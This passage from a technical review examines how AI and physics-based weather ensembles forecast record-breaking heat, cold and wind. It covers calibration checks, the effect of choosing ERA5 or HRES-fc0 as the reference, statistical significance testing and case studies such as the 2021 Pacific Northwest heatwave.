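| U-Cast | 2.22 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |

All four AI ensembles had better tail scores than the IFS ensemble here, but two forecast more than twice as many deep records as occurred, and the other two forecast about a third fewer than occurred.

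These ratios rest on only 28 cases. Suppose those cases came from four heatwaves, with seven cases each. With the same forecasts, U-Cast's ratio would have been about 1.5 if six heatwaves had happened by chance, and WeatherNext 2's would have been about 1.4 if only two had. The AI ratios are therefore weak evidence of a fault in either direction. The IFS ensemble's ratio would still be about 5.5 with six heatwaves, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

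The same IFS ensemble forecast too few records in one study and far too many deep ones in the other. Part of the shortfall comes from the time of day, since Wessel and colleagues' three-day forecasts are mostly for the night and the ensemble was much better calibrated by day. The excess may come from places where temperatures vary little. If the local standard deviation is 0.5 K, a forecast 1 K too warm can turn a temperature equal to the old record into a record at depth 2. A few such places could produce many false deep records even if the ensemble was too cool elsewhere.

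The AI ensembles did well on heat but not on wind. Ten days ahead, at depth 2, WeatherNext 2 forecast 5.3 times as many wind records as occurred, and GenCast-mini forecast 6.9 times as many.

The ratio can also be 1 because errors cancel out. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance of a record both on the coast, where the true chance is 20%, and in the mountains, where it is zero. If it makes the same number of forecasts for each, the ratio is 1 even though every forecast is wrong.

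### Records above every ensemble member

Another check is the miss share, the percentage of records that were more extreme than every forecast in the ensemble. For the heat records of 2022, the miss share was 39–45% for the IFS ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. In a calibrated ensemble of *M* members, the real outcome behaves like one more member, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the *M* + 1 values. If the true chance of a record is *p*, the expected miss share is

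[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*M* + 1)] / [(*M* + 1) × *p*]

| True chance of a record | Miss share, 50 members | Miss share, 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% |

A miss share of about 40% would therefore be normal for a perfect 50-member ensemble if records usually occurred on days when their true chance was about 4%. But the AI ensembles missed far fewer records without forecasting many more than occurred, which suggests that the records were more predictable than that 4% chance implies. WeatherNext 2's extra members don't explain the gap, because going from 50 members to 64 lowers a perfect ensemble's miss share by at most about a fifth.

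The more likely cause is that the IFS members were too close together. Their spread should match the typical error of their average, but it was only 65–70% of that error at short lead times, rising to about 88% at five days. The real temperature was also above all the members' forecasts much more often than it was below all of them.

Exaggerating extremes also lowers the miss share, so the miss share means little without the occurrence ratio. The corrected IFS ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, as few as the AI ensembles did, but it forecast far too many records.

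The miss share against weather station observations was 62–63% for the IFS ensemble and 50–52% for the AI ensembles. Users should therefore expect even the AI ensembles to miss the record at a particular station about half the time, unless a forecaster first adjusts them to local conditions.

### Where a better score comes from

Because a tail score includes every case, a tester can divide it into two parts:

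average score = (total score on record cases + total score on other cases) / number of cases

In an invented example, a record is broken on 10 days out of 1,000. Two systems both give a 50% chance of a record on those 10 days and no chance on 890 other days. They give different probabilities on the remaining 100 days, when a record looked possible but didn't happen.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
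| Forecast on the 10 record days | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast on 100 other days | 20% | 10% |
| Total Brier score on record days | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total Brier score on other days | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 |

System B's score is 46% better than System A's, entirely because of its forecasts for days without a record. The improvement reflects real skill, because B separates the dangerous days from the others more clearly. Someone who acts on any forecast above 15% would act on 110 days with A but only 10 with B. However, B's warnings are no stronger than A's when a record is coming.

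Van Velthoven and colleagues found a very similar real case. The table shows how much the AI ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS for forecasts two days ahead, and how much of that improvement came from cases where the temperature did not pass the threshold.

| Threshold | AI ensemble | Improvement | Share from cases that did not pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat record | WeatherNext 2 | 20.8% | About 99% |
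| Heat record | The other three | 18.0–34.4% | 54–58% |
| Heat, depth 2 | WeatherNext 2 | 60.9% | Over 100% |
| Cold, depth 2 | GenCast-mini | 29.5% | About 14% |
| Cold, depth 2 | WeatherNext 2 | 41.5% | Below 0% |

A share over 100% means that WeatherNext 2 did worse than the IFS ensemble on the deep heat records themselves but more than made up for it on the other cases. For deep cold records, its good overall score came from the events themselves, where it averaged 0.38 K compared with 0.74 K for the IFS ensemble, and it did slightly worse on the other cases.

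Neither part is a fair score by itself, because a forecaster can improve the first by exaggerating and get a perfect score on the second by never forecasting a record. The IFS ensemble predicted deep heat records about eight times too often, which would have helped its score on the 28 that occurred, so its better score on those cases is weak evidence that it forecasts deep heat well.

Wessel and colleagues also found a clearer AI advantage on records. Measured against HRES-fc0, the averages of the two AI ensembles had errors of 1.4–2.9 K on heat records, compared with 2.8–4.1 K for the IFS ensemble. A model can also score well on this measure by exaggerating, but the AI ensembles forecast about the right number of records, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the result.

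### Whether the forecast sizes are right

A system can forecast the right number of records and still be wrong about how far they pass the old ones. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for trusting forecasts of extremes: events beyond a threshold must occur as often as forecast, and their sizes must match the forecast sizes. Scores can't replace these checks, because Allen and colleagues prove that even several proper scores together can't reliably detect errors in the far tail.

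To check the sizes, the tester takes each record that fell and calculates

*z* = forecast probability between the old record and the outcome / forecast probability beyond the old record

Suppose the old record is 40 °C and a forecast gives a 20% chance of beating it: 10% for 40–41 °C, 6% for 41–42 °C and 4% for anything higher. If the temperature peaks at 41 °C, *z* is the 10% chance of a new record up to that temperature divided by the 20% chance of any new record, or 0.5. If it peaks at 42 °C, *z* is 16/20, or 0.8. Over many records, half of the *z* values should be below 0.5 and 80% below 0.8. If most are close to 1, new records are beating the old ones by more than the forecasts suggested.

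A model whose forecasts stalled just above the old record would produce many values close to 1. Wessel and colleagues found no sign of this in WeatherNext 2 or WeatherGen. At every threshold, including the record, the share of values below any given *z* was within two percentage points of the ideal. For *z* = 0.8, between 78% and 82% of the values were lower. This is good evidence against a general cap on AI forecasts of heat, although it covers only two models and one year.

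The check is less sensitive than those figures suggest. When a 64-member ensemble gives a 5% chance of a record, only about three members exceed it, and the forecast sizes depend on those few values. Wessel and colleagues fill the gaps between members with random numbers, a standard method that can make real errors harder to detect.

Allen and colleagues show that neither condition is enough on its own. A forecaster could get the sizes right but always give twice the true probability of a record. The opposite happens if you shuffle the dates in a perfect set of July forecasts for one town. The total number of records forecast stays the same, so the occurrence ratio is still about 1. But the forecast now matched with a record day was usually made for a more ordinary day, so the real temperature goes further past the record than the forecast suggests.

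A forecast can meet both conditions on average even if its errors only cancel out. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a forecaster who predicts too high half the time and too low the other half passes the overall check. The global results therefore don't show that, in a particular region, the event follows a 20% warning 20% of the time. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend also checking whether events given a certain probability occur at that frequency.

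### What errors in the probabilities cost

The cost–loss model shows when such errors matter. Protection costs *C*, and an extreme event causes a loss *L* if nobody has prepared. With a probability *p*, the expected loss without protection is *pL*, so protecting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Price and colleagues give the example of moving relief supplies into place before extreme heat. If this costs a twentieth of the public health loss it would prevent, the authorities should act whenever the probability of extreme heat is above 5%.

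Suppose a user relies on a system that forecasts deep heat records 8.3 times too often. If the excess is the same for all its forecasts, an event given a 10% probability happens about 1.2% of the time. Acting on 1,000 such forecasts at 1 unit each would cost 1,000 units, while doing nothing would cost about 240, from 12 events at 20 units each. The system may still identify the riskiest days well, but taking its probabilities literally would waste most of the money spent on acting.

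Researchers often summarise a forecast's usefulness as its relative economic value, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that are no better than always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. Price and colleagues found that GenCast had higher relative economic value than the IFS ensemble for heat beyond the 99.99th percentile, across a range of cost–loss ratios.

But relative economic value can hide poor calibration. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts up to six hours ahead, tries many probability thresholds for each cost–loss ratio and reports the value at the best one. If a system's probabilities were all eight times too high, a threshold eight times higher would give the same decisions and value as correct probabilities would. A real user would have to know about the error in advance to choose that threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision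 Skill* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the measure does not account for whether the costs users expect match the costs they incur.

The best forecast also depends on the user. In an invented example, an extreme occurs on 20 of 1,000 days and causes a loss of 100 units each time if the user is unprotected. Forecast A raises many alarms, and Forecast B raises few.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
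|---|---|---|
| Extremes caught | 16 | 10 |
| Extremes missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 24 | 4 |
| Total cost if protection costs 5 | 600 | 1,070 |
| Total cost if protection costs 50 | 2,400 | 1,700 |

A is better than B only when protection costs less than about 23% of the loss. Never protecting would cost 2,000 units, so when protection costs 50, users would do better to ignore A.

Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, found that in some southern European cities HRES caught more of the extremes and was the better choice where protection was cheap relative to the loss. The AI model AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better where protection cost more. The preferred model also depended on the location and on whether the forecast was for temperature or wind.

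The evidence is limited to one year. The study's *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026) lists five-day forecasts from March 2024 to March 2025, with ERA5 as the reference. Both models also give single forecasts, so part of the difference between them may come from the temperature or wind speed at which a user reacts. Someone who reacted to slightly lower AIFS values would catch more extremes but also get more false alarms. If its probabilities are right, an ensemble makes this adjustment easier, because each user can choose the probability at which to act based on their costs.

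Olivetti and colleagues also extended the cost–loss model to include compounding losses and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed which forecast was more valuable. A forecasting model that improves mainly by giving fewer false alarms, as WeatherNext 2 did for heat records, could therefore be more valuable than the basic cost–loss model suggests.

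## How reference data and sample size change the ranking

A forecast's score depends on which dataset the tester accepts as the truth. A test of record-breaking events uses such reference data for three separate jobs:

- The baseline data set the old record.
- The event data show whether the record fell.
- The error data give the value that the forecast should have matched.

Suppose ERA5, as the baseline, gives a cell a July record of 44.0 °C. On one day in the test year, the temperature there is 44.5 °C in ERA5 and 43.6 °C in HRES-fc0. The record fell if ERA5 supplies the event data but not if HRES-fc0 does. The error data then decide which of two models did better:

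| Error data | Model A forecasts 44.4 °C | Model B forecasts 43.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, 44.5 °C | 0.1 K too low | 0.8 K too low |
| HRES-fc0, 43.6 °C | 0.8 K too high | 0.1 K too high |

### The 2020 ranking under four combinations

When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 forecasts, they always took the baseline from ERA5 and varied the event data and the error data independently. The table shows the RMSE of two-day-ahead HRES and GraphCast forecasts on observed records, in kelvins for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

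| Event data | Error data | Heat: HRES | Heat: GraphCast | Cold: HRES | Cold: GraphCast | Wind: HRES | Wind: GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| HRES-fc0 | ERA5 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.01 | 1.52 |

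The top two rows use the same forecasts and the same records, and differ only in the data used to measure error. In the first row, GraphCast wins on heat and cold, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi also beat HRES. In the second, HRES beats all three. The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which found HRES ahead, takes its AI errors from the first row and its HRES errors from the second. For heat, it therefore compares an AI error of 1.42 K with an HRES error of 0.87 K.

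Changing the reference data can flip the ranking because it shifts every model's average error by the same amount, which is the average difference between the two datasets on the chosen cases. If ERA5 is on average 1 K warmer than HRES-fc0 on those cases, two models with average errors of −0.4 K and −1.1 K against ERA5 have average errors of +0.6 K and −0.1 K against HRES-fc0. The models are still 0.7 K apart, but the second is now closer to zero.

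The same reversal occurs in ordinary weather. Over all cases, GraphCast has a temperature error of 0.98 K and HRES 1.60 K when measured against ERA5, but 1.36 K and 0.96 K when measured against HRES-fc0. When ERA5 is used for all three purposes, moving from all cases to heat records raises GraphCast's error by 46% and HRES's by 42%, so records are hardly any harder for the AI model than for the physics-based one, relative to each model's everyday performance. When HRES-fc0 supplies both the event and the error data, the increases are 33% and 21%, so GraphCast does worsen somewhat more than HRES.

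For wind, by contrast, HRES has a smaller error on observed records than all three AI models in all four rows, and it keeps this lead in forecasts five and ten days ahead. Over all cases, however, the AI models forecast wind better than HRES when measured against ERA5. HRES's error against ERA5 more than doubles, from 0.65 m/s over all cases to 1.35 m/s on wind records, but GraphCast's rises even more, from 0.59 to 1.59 m/s. The choice of reference data can't explain the AI models' weakness on wind records, but smoothing still can.

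The event data also change how many records a model appears to catch. These are the results for heat two days ahead:

| Event data | HRES precision | HRES recall | GraphCast precision | GraphCast recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 34.7% | 24.9% | 74.3% | 34.0% |
| HRES-fc0 | 43.9% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 39.6% |

HRES predicts two-thirds of the heat records in its own analysis but only a quarter of those in ERA5. On ERA5, GraphCast does better than HRES on both measures.

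### Why ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagree

ERA5 comes from a model version that the European Centre introduced in 2016, with a grid of about 31 km. HRES-fc0 for 2022 comes from a much newer version with a 9 km grid. A finer grid resolves valleys, ridges and coastlines that a coarse one averages together, so temperatures in the two datasets can differ by several degrees in mountains even when both show the same weather pattern.

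HRES-fc0 and ERA5 also differ in their average climates. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that monthly maximum temperatures in HRES-fc0 are about one local standard deviation lower than in ERA5 over tropical land, and about one higher over tropical oceans. Because the baseline comes from ERA5, this offset has the same effect as raising the heat record over land and lowering it over oceans. HRES-fc0 shows new heat records almost every month over the tropical Atlantic, where ERA5 shows few. On land, several 2022 heatwaves that are clear in ERA5, including those in India and Pakistan in March and the Yangtze basin in summer, look weak in HRES-fc0.

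The result is two rather different lists of events. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with 317,268 in common. Of the 1.1 million cases on either list, 29% appear on both. The lists overlap less as events get rarer. At the 90th percentile, 65% of the ERA5 cases are also in HRES-fc0, compared with 51% for records.

Many of the mismatches are near misses, where the other dataset has a record in a neighbouring cell or on a nearby day. Someone issuing a regional heat warning would hardly notice the difference, but cell-by-cell scoring counts each near miss as a full error.

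Using HRES-fc0 for all three purposes would remove the offset, but no comparable long archive of it exists. When an HRES-fc0 value breaks an ERA5 record, the result may reflect differences between the two datasets' climates as much as the weather.

### Scoring each system against its own reference

Researchers usually score models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and score HRES and the operational AI models against HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard way to avoid unfair comparisons. This is sensible because a model that has learned ERA5's climate should not lose points for reproducing it.

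Two systems scored against different references are tested on different sets of records. On the coarser grid of the rerun, only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also in HRES-fc0. The totals for 2020 on the full grid, 162,751 and 170,136, are similar and make the two lists look more alike than they are.

Scoring every system against the same reference data favours whichever system learned from that data. Against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2, which its developers fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, had an ordinary temperature CRPS (lower is better) 31% below the IFS ensemble's two days ahead. The three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 had scores 43–61% higher than the IFS ensemble's. When ERA5 was the reference, those three beat the IFS ensemble on heat records at every lead time. Against HRES-fc0, they generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at the record temperature itself and better only at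 temperatures further above it. GenCast-mini's five-day forecasts did not beat the IFS ensemble even there. The claim that AI ensembles in general forecast record heat better therefore depends partly on using ERA5 as the reference.

Wessel and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the reference data. The original GenCast, trained on ERA5, clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record-breaking events in 2020 when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all the models when HRES-fc0 was. The two operational AI models beat the IFS ensemble against HRES-fc0, but lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas against ERA5. Most of their deficit against ERA5 came from events that broke records only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave these events a high probability, which counted as a success against HRES-fc0 and a false alarm against ERA5.

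Changing the reference data can also change whether a model appears to forecast too few or too many records. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast only 37% as many heat records in 2022 as occurred in ERA5. Wessel and colleagues had found almost exactly the right number against HRES-fc0. The two studies also differ in grid, lead times and the use of daily maxima, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. The raw IFS ensemble showed the opposite change, from too few records against HRES-fc0 to slightly too many against ERA5.

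Different starting states can bias a comparison even when every model is scored against the same reference. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) scores six AI models and the American physics-based model, GFS, against ERA5. The AI models also start from ERA5, while GFS starts from its own analysis, so part of any gap in scores over the first day or two of the forecast comes from the difference between the analyses.

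Statistical adjustment makes the choice of reference less important. Biegert and colleagues' procedure removes any constant offset between a model and the reference. They repeated their test of 2020 records with the European Centre's analyses as the reference and operational AI models in place of the ERA5-based ones. GraphCast, whose operational version was trained on 2020 data, still generally beat HRES, but Pangu-Weather beat it mainly for wind and record-low pressure.

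### Testing against weather stations

Thermometer readings are a reference that neither forecasting system produced. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations from HadISD, a quality-controlled archive, and compared each with the forecast for the nearest land cell if that cell was within 30 km. They set each station's record thresholds from its own 1979–2017 readings for the same month and hour. This avoids the offset between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, because the same instrument measured both the old record and the new temperature.

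The operational AI ensembles won again. The table shows how much lower their Brier scores for heat records were than the IFS ensemble's:

| Reference and lead time | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0, 72 hours | 24% | 21% |
| Stations, 72 hours | 10% | 7% |
| Stations, 84 hours | 19% | 16% |

At 72 hours, the advantage is less than half as large when forecasts are scored against stations as when they are scored against HRES-fc0. Some of that drop is probably unavoidable, because a station record can depend on a hillside or a car park that no global model represents. This adds the same unpredictable error to every system's score. Some of the drop may also occur because the AI models trained on HRES-fc0, which helped them when they were scored against it.

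This is the best evidence so far that the AI lead on record heat isn't just a product of the reference data, but it has gaps. Station readings feed into both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, so they are not fully independent of the data used for training and starting states. Wessel and colleagues accepted stations with as few as 20 years of readings for a given month and hour. In a stable climate, such a station breaks its record about twice as often as one with 39 years, so some of the station "records" are milder events. They also tested only heat and operational models. The dispute over wind, where HRES's advantage is most consistent, still needs a station test.

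### Errors in the reference itself

Two references can also agree and both be wrong. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) noticed that GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were sometimes about 5 K colder than ERA5. The error was in ERA5.

ERA5 produces air temperatures near the ground by adjusting a short forecast towards reports from the 50 nearest stations. It discards reports that differ from the forecast by more than 7.5 °C. If a station has no report for the right time, ERA5 can use one from up to three hours earlier or later. Stations are sparse over Ethiopia, and a few mistimed reports can make ERA5 too warm across an area about 1,000 km wide. This happened on about 7% of dates at 06 UTC. The European Centre's operational analysis has the same error, so using it as the reference instead would not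 expose the error.

GraphCast had largely learned not to reproduce these false warm spells, so scoring it against ERA5 counts some correct forecasts as errors. The effect on the record tests is probably small, because they mostly use 00 and 12 UTC, when the false warm spells are much rarer. A test with separate records for 06 UTC would be more affected.

When testers know roughly how often a reference is wrong, they can correct the score. Let *r*₀ be the chance that the reference reports a record when none occurred, and *r*₁ the chance that it misses a real one. For a forecast probability *p* and a reported outcome *y*, coded 1 or 0, the corrected Brier score is

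(*p* − *y*)² + *r*ᵧ(2*p* − 1)(1 − 2*y*) / (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁)

where *r*ᵧ is *r*₀ if *y* = 0 and *r*₁ if *y* = 1. Suppose the reference misses half of all records (*r*₁ = 0.5) and reports a false one in 1,000 cases (*r*₀ = 0.001). A 40% forecast then scores 0.56 if the reference reports a record and 0.16 if it doesn't. When a record really falls, each report is equally likely, so the average is 0.36. That is exactly what the forecast would have scored against the truth, (0.4 − 1)².

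Wessel and colleagues treated ERA5 as the truth and HRES-fc0 as the faulty reference, and then swapped them. They estimated the error rates for each month and for ten ranges of forecast probability. The AI ensembles ranked higher in both cases.

However, when ERA5 is the assumed truth, the corrected score estimates the score against ERA5, which the researchers also calculated directly. The direct calculation put the IFS ensemble ahead at the highest thresholds. The two scores should roughly agree but don't, so the correction probably doesn't work well for records. One likely reason is that the correction uses the same error rates for every location, while the real differences are concentrated in places such as mountains and the tropics. The station results are stronger evidence.

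### How many separate events a test contains

Even with perfect reference data, a year of records is a smaller sample than it seems. Zhang and colleagues put 95% confidence bands around their errors with the formula

RMSE ± 1.96 × σ / (2 × RMSE × √*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the squared errors and *n* is the number of record cases. This treats every case as a separate piece of evidence. But when a heatwave covers 500 cells, a model that misses it in one cell will probably miss it in most of the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a solution to future research. Their check with only the largest exceedance per cell and month removes much of the repetition in time but none of it in space.

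In a hypothetical case, the 162,751 heat records of 2020 come from 200 weather events of equal size, or about 814 records each. If errors within an event have a correlation of *r* and different events are independent, the correct band is wider than the simple one by a factor of

√(1 + 813*r*)

The next table gives the 95% band for the average error if forecast errors on records have a standard deviation of 1.5 K.

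| Correlation within an event | Equivalent number of independent cases | 95% band | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162,751 | ±0.007 K | None |
| 0.1 | About 2,000 | ±0.07 K | 9 times |
| 0.5 | About 400 | ±0.15 K | 20 times |
| 1 | 200 | ±0.21 K | 29 times |

Even a weak correlation makes the simple band far too narrow. Real events also differ in size, which increases the uncertainty further. If the 20 largest events supplied half the records and errors within each event were identical, the sample would be equivalent to only about 72 independent cases, and the band would be ±0.35 K.

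Bands this wide cast doubt on small differences, such as the 0.06 K between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on heat records in the 2020 rerun. They would be too narrow to account for a gap of half a kelvin, such as the one between HRES and GraphCast in the original arrangement.

### Resampling blocks of days

Nobody knows the true number of events or how correlated the cases within each event are, so testers estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data. An ordinary bootstrap draws cases at random, with replacement, until it has a sample of the original size, then recalculates the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies. Like the formula, this method treats cases from the same heatwave as independent, so its uncertainty bands are too narrow.

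A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days instead. A year divides into 73 five-day blocks, and each new sample consists of 73 blocks drawn with replacement, so some blocks appear more than once and others not at all. All cells for a given date stay together, so the method preserves the links between neighbouring cells as well as between successive days.

Wessel and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples, usually in five-day blocks, and reached the same conclusions with one-day and ten-day blocks. Wang and colleagues used seven-day blocks, so their test of 292 starting dates contained only 42 blocks. That number is a better guide to the test's size than the millions of combinations of cell, date and lead time.

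The blocks have to be longer than the events. A three-week heatwave spans several five-day blocks, and the bootstrap treats them as independent.

### Comparing two models on the same days

Two models often have large errors on the same days, so a good test compares their scores day by day. Suppose each model's average score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.98. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of only 0.1 K. A tester who ignored the pairing would expect 0.7 K and would miss many real differences.

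The Diebold–Mariano test, which Wessel and colleagues used, starts from the difference *d* between the two scores on each date. The test statistic is

DM = average of *d* / √(*V*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of dates. If the models are equally good, it should fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of tests. The variance *V* includes a correction for the similarity of nearby days:

*V* = γ₀ + 2 × sum of (1 − *k*/(*L* + 1)) × γₖ, for *k* = 1 to *L*

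Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance of *d*, and γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* days apart. Wessel and colleagues set *L* to the lead time in days plus three, so *L* is 6 for a three-day forecast.

Suppose the average difference over 365 days is 0.02 K, with the daily standard deviation of 0.1 K from the example above. If the days were independent, the statistic would be 3.8, which is very strong evidence. If the correlation between differences is 0.6 after one day, 0.36 after two, 0.22 after three and so on, *V* is three times as large and the statistic drops to 2.2, which is only just significant.

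Wang and colleagues get a similar benefit by using the same resampled dates for both systems they compare. One is STAC, a neural network they developed to turn Pangu-Weather's single forecasts into an ensemble, and the other is a statistically corrected WeatherNext 2. STAC's Brier score for heat records was about 11% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 8–13%. At the 99th percentile, the interval for the difference included zero.

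### Allowing for many comparisons

A study that runs 420 tests at the 5% level should expect about 21 significant results even if no model is better than any other. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of such false findings. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

and accepts that result and all those before it. With 420 tests, a single significant result would need a p-value below about 0.0001. If every p-value is below 0.05, all of them pass.

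Correcting for multiple tests changed nothing when Wessel and colleagues compared the two AI ensembles and the corrected IFS ensemble with the raw IFS ensemble, because all 420 differences were significant. Biegert and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests in their maps of the best model at each location. They required a winner to beat every rival separately, which already makes false winners rare, and they found no winner in most places.

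Neither method accounts for a poor choice of reference. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records is clearly significant when scored against HRES-fc0, but the IFS ensemble was ahead when scored against ERA5. The choice of reference evidently matters more here than which days happened to fall in the test year.

### Counts far beyond the record

Both problems are worst for the records that broke the old one by the largest margins. The table shows how many land cases in the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues broke the old record by more than two local standard deviations.

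| Extreme and year | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2020 | 62 | 25 |
| Heat, 2022 | 28 | 21 |
| Cold, 2020 | 10 | 23 |
| Cold, 2022 | 203 | 261 |
| Wind, 2020 | 112 | 467 |
| Wind, 2022 | 200 | 552 |

In ERA5, the number of deep cold records rose from 10 to 203 between the two years. The count would almost never change that much if the records were independent, so most of the 203 probably came from a few cold spells. For wind in 2020, the choice of reference data changes the count by a factor of four.

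The 28 heat cases of 2022 could in principle come from a single afternoon. Cells on the 1.5° grid are about 167 km across at the equator, so a heatwave 1,000 km wide covers about 36 of them. A block bootstrap wouldn't solve this problem. If all 28 cases fell within one five-day block, 37% of the resamples would contain no deep heat records, so their occurrence ratios would be undefined. Van Velthoven and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive and advise caution for records this deep.

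In Wang and colleagues' study, uncertainty grows quickly as events become more extreme. For any heat record, STAC's occurrence ratio was 1.07, with a 95% interval of 1.01–1.16. For temperatures at least one standard deviation beyond the record (here, the standard deviation of daily temperatures), the interval was 0.59–1.77, so STAC could be forecasting far too few of these events or far too many. That interval is based on 654 cases, but the study counts each hot day in each cell seven times, once for each lead time from one to seven days, so there are only about 93 separate hot days across all cells.

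Testing on more years would help because each year brings new heatwaves, but using a finer grid would not. Splitting each 1.5° cell into 0.25° cells could turn 28 cases into about 1,000 without adding a heatwave.

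## Studying single events and their physical structure

A few large events can supply most of the record cases in a test year, so testers can learn a lot by studying one of them closely. Unlike a year's average score, a case study shows where and when a forecast predicted the heat or wind, and how the forecast changed as the event approached.

A case study can also test hazards that depend on several variables at once. Pasche and colleagues did this for the winter storm that caused power cuts in Texas in February 2021. They calculated the wind chill from the temperature *T* in °C and the wind speed *v* in km/h:

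wind chill = 13.12 + 0.6215*T* − 11.37*v*^0.16 + 0.3965*T* × *v*^0.16

At −15 °C with a 30 km/h wind, the wind chill is −26 °C. Forecasting the temperature 5 K too warm makes the predicted wind chill 6.5 K too high, while forecasting half the true wind speed makes it only 3 K too high. Most of the wind-chill error in the Texas forecasts also came from temperature. Near the city of College Station, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had much smaller errors than HRES.

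The same researchers found a more basic problem when they studied a humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023. None of the three AI models they tested forecasts humidity near the ground, which largely determines how dangerous heat is. They had to substitute humidity from slightly higher up, and the AI models then underestimated the danger over Bangladesh more than HRES did. A table of scores for the variables a model forecasts would not show that near-ground humidity is missing.

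### Choosing cases

One event can't show which model is better in general. Messori and colleagues cite a second study of the Texas freeze, in which the AI model Aurora matched the American physics-based model, GFS, in forecasts one day ahead but was less accurate by day seven. The two studies compared different models, but reading only one could give someone the wrong idea about how well AI models predict extreme cold.

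Choosing test events because they happened favours models that exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Choosing them for the damage they did may also bias the test against the physics-based models that weather services relied on at the time, such as HRES. Pasche and colleagues point out that a poor forecast may be one reason an event did so much damage, so a list of disasters could contain too many events that HRES forecast poorly.

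A better method is to select events with a rule based only on observations, such as three days above a certain temperature, and to set that rule before looking at any forecasts. The tester then uses every event that meets the rule, or a random sample of them. The test also needs to include days when a model forecast an extreme that didn't occur. Scoring the days after an event also helps, since a model whose forecasts are always too hot will be wrong once the heat ends.

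### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

This heatwave killed more than 1,400 people and was hard for every model to predict. Pasche and colleagues found that in the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, the errors of HRES and the AI models reached at least twice the size of a typical ten-day HRES error. In Portland, they reached four times that size.

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES had similar-sized errors in these cities, while FourCastNet's were larger. But in the regional average described earlier, HRES did better at short lead times. Three grid cells are probably too few to show a moderate difference that is clear in a regional average.

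The ranking changed in early July, when temperatures fell sharply. HRES then had larger errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, especially in Seattle and Portland, because it had more trouble predicting the drop. A test limited to record-breaking days would not have shown this weakness.

Pasche and colleagues scored HRES and the AI models against different reference data. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, re-examined the heatwave using AI forecasts that started from the European Centre's analyses. AIFS, the Centre's AI model, was the only AI model to predict the highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time. None of the AI models beat HRES on the warmest overnight low, which matters because people need cooler nights to recover.

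The AIFS result is weak evidence that the model can extrapolate, because AIFS may have trained on the heatwave. McGovern and colleagues note that recent models sometimes train on the whole ERA5 archive. The benchmark also uses the operational version of GraphCast, whose training data run through 2021 and so include the heatwave.

### The High Plains cold front of December 2022

On 21 December 2022, an Arctic cold front crossed the US High Plains. Around Cheyenne, Wyoming, the temperature fell by more than 22 °C in under an hour and more than 33 °C in under 12 hours, according to the National Weather Service's *2022 12 21 arctic cold front* (2022). By the next morning, most of the area was between −26 and −34 °C.

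Messori and colleagues summarise a study of the front by Schumacher and colleagues, who report a record fall of 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce its extreme sharpness. High-resolution physics-based models produced a sharp front, though it was weaker than the real one. A simulation with a 600 m grid improved the structure further but still moved the front too slowly.

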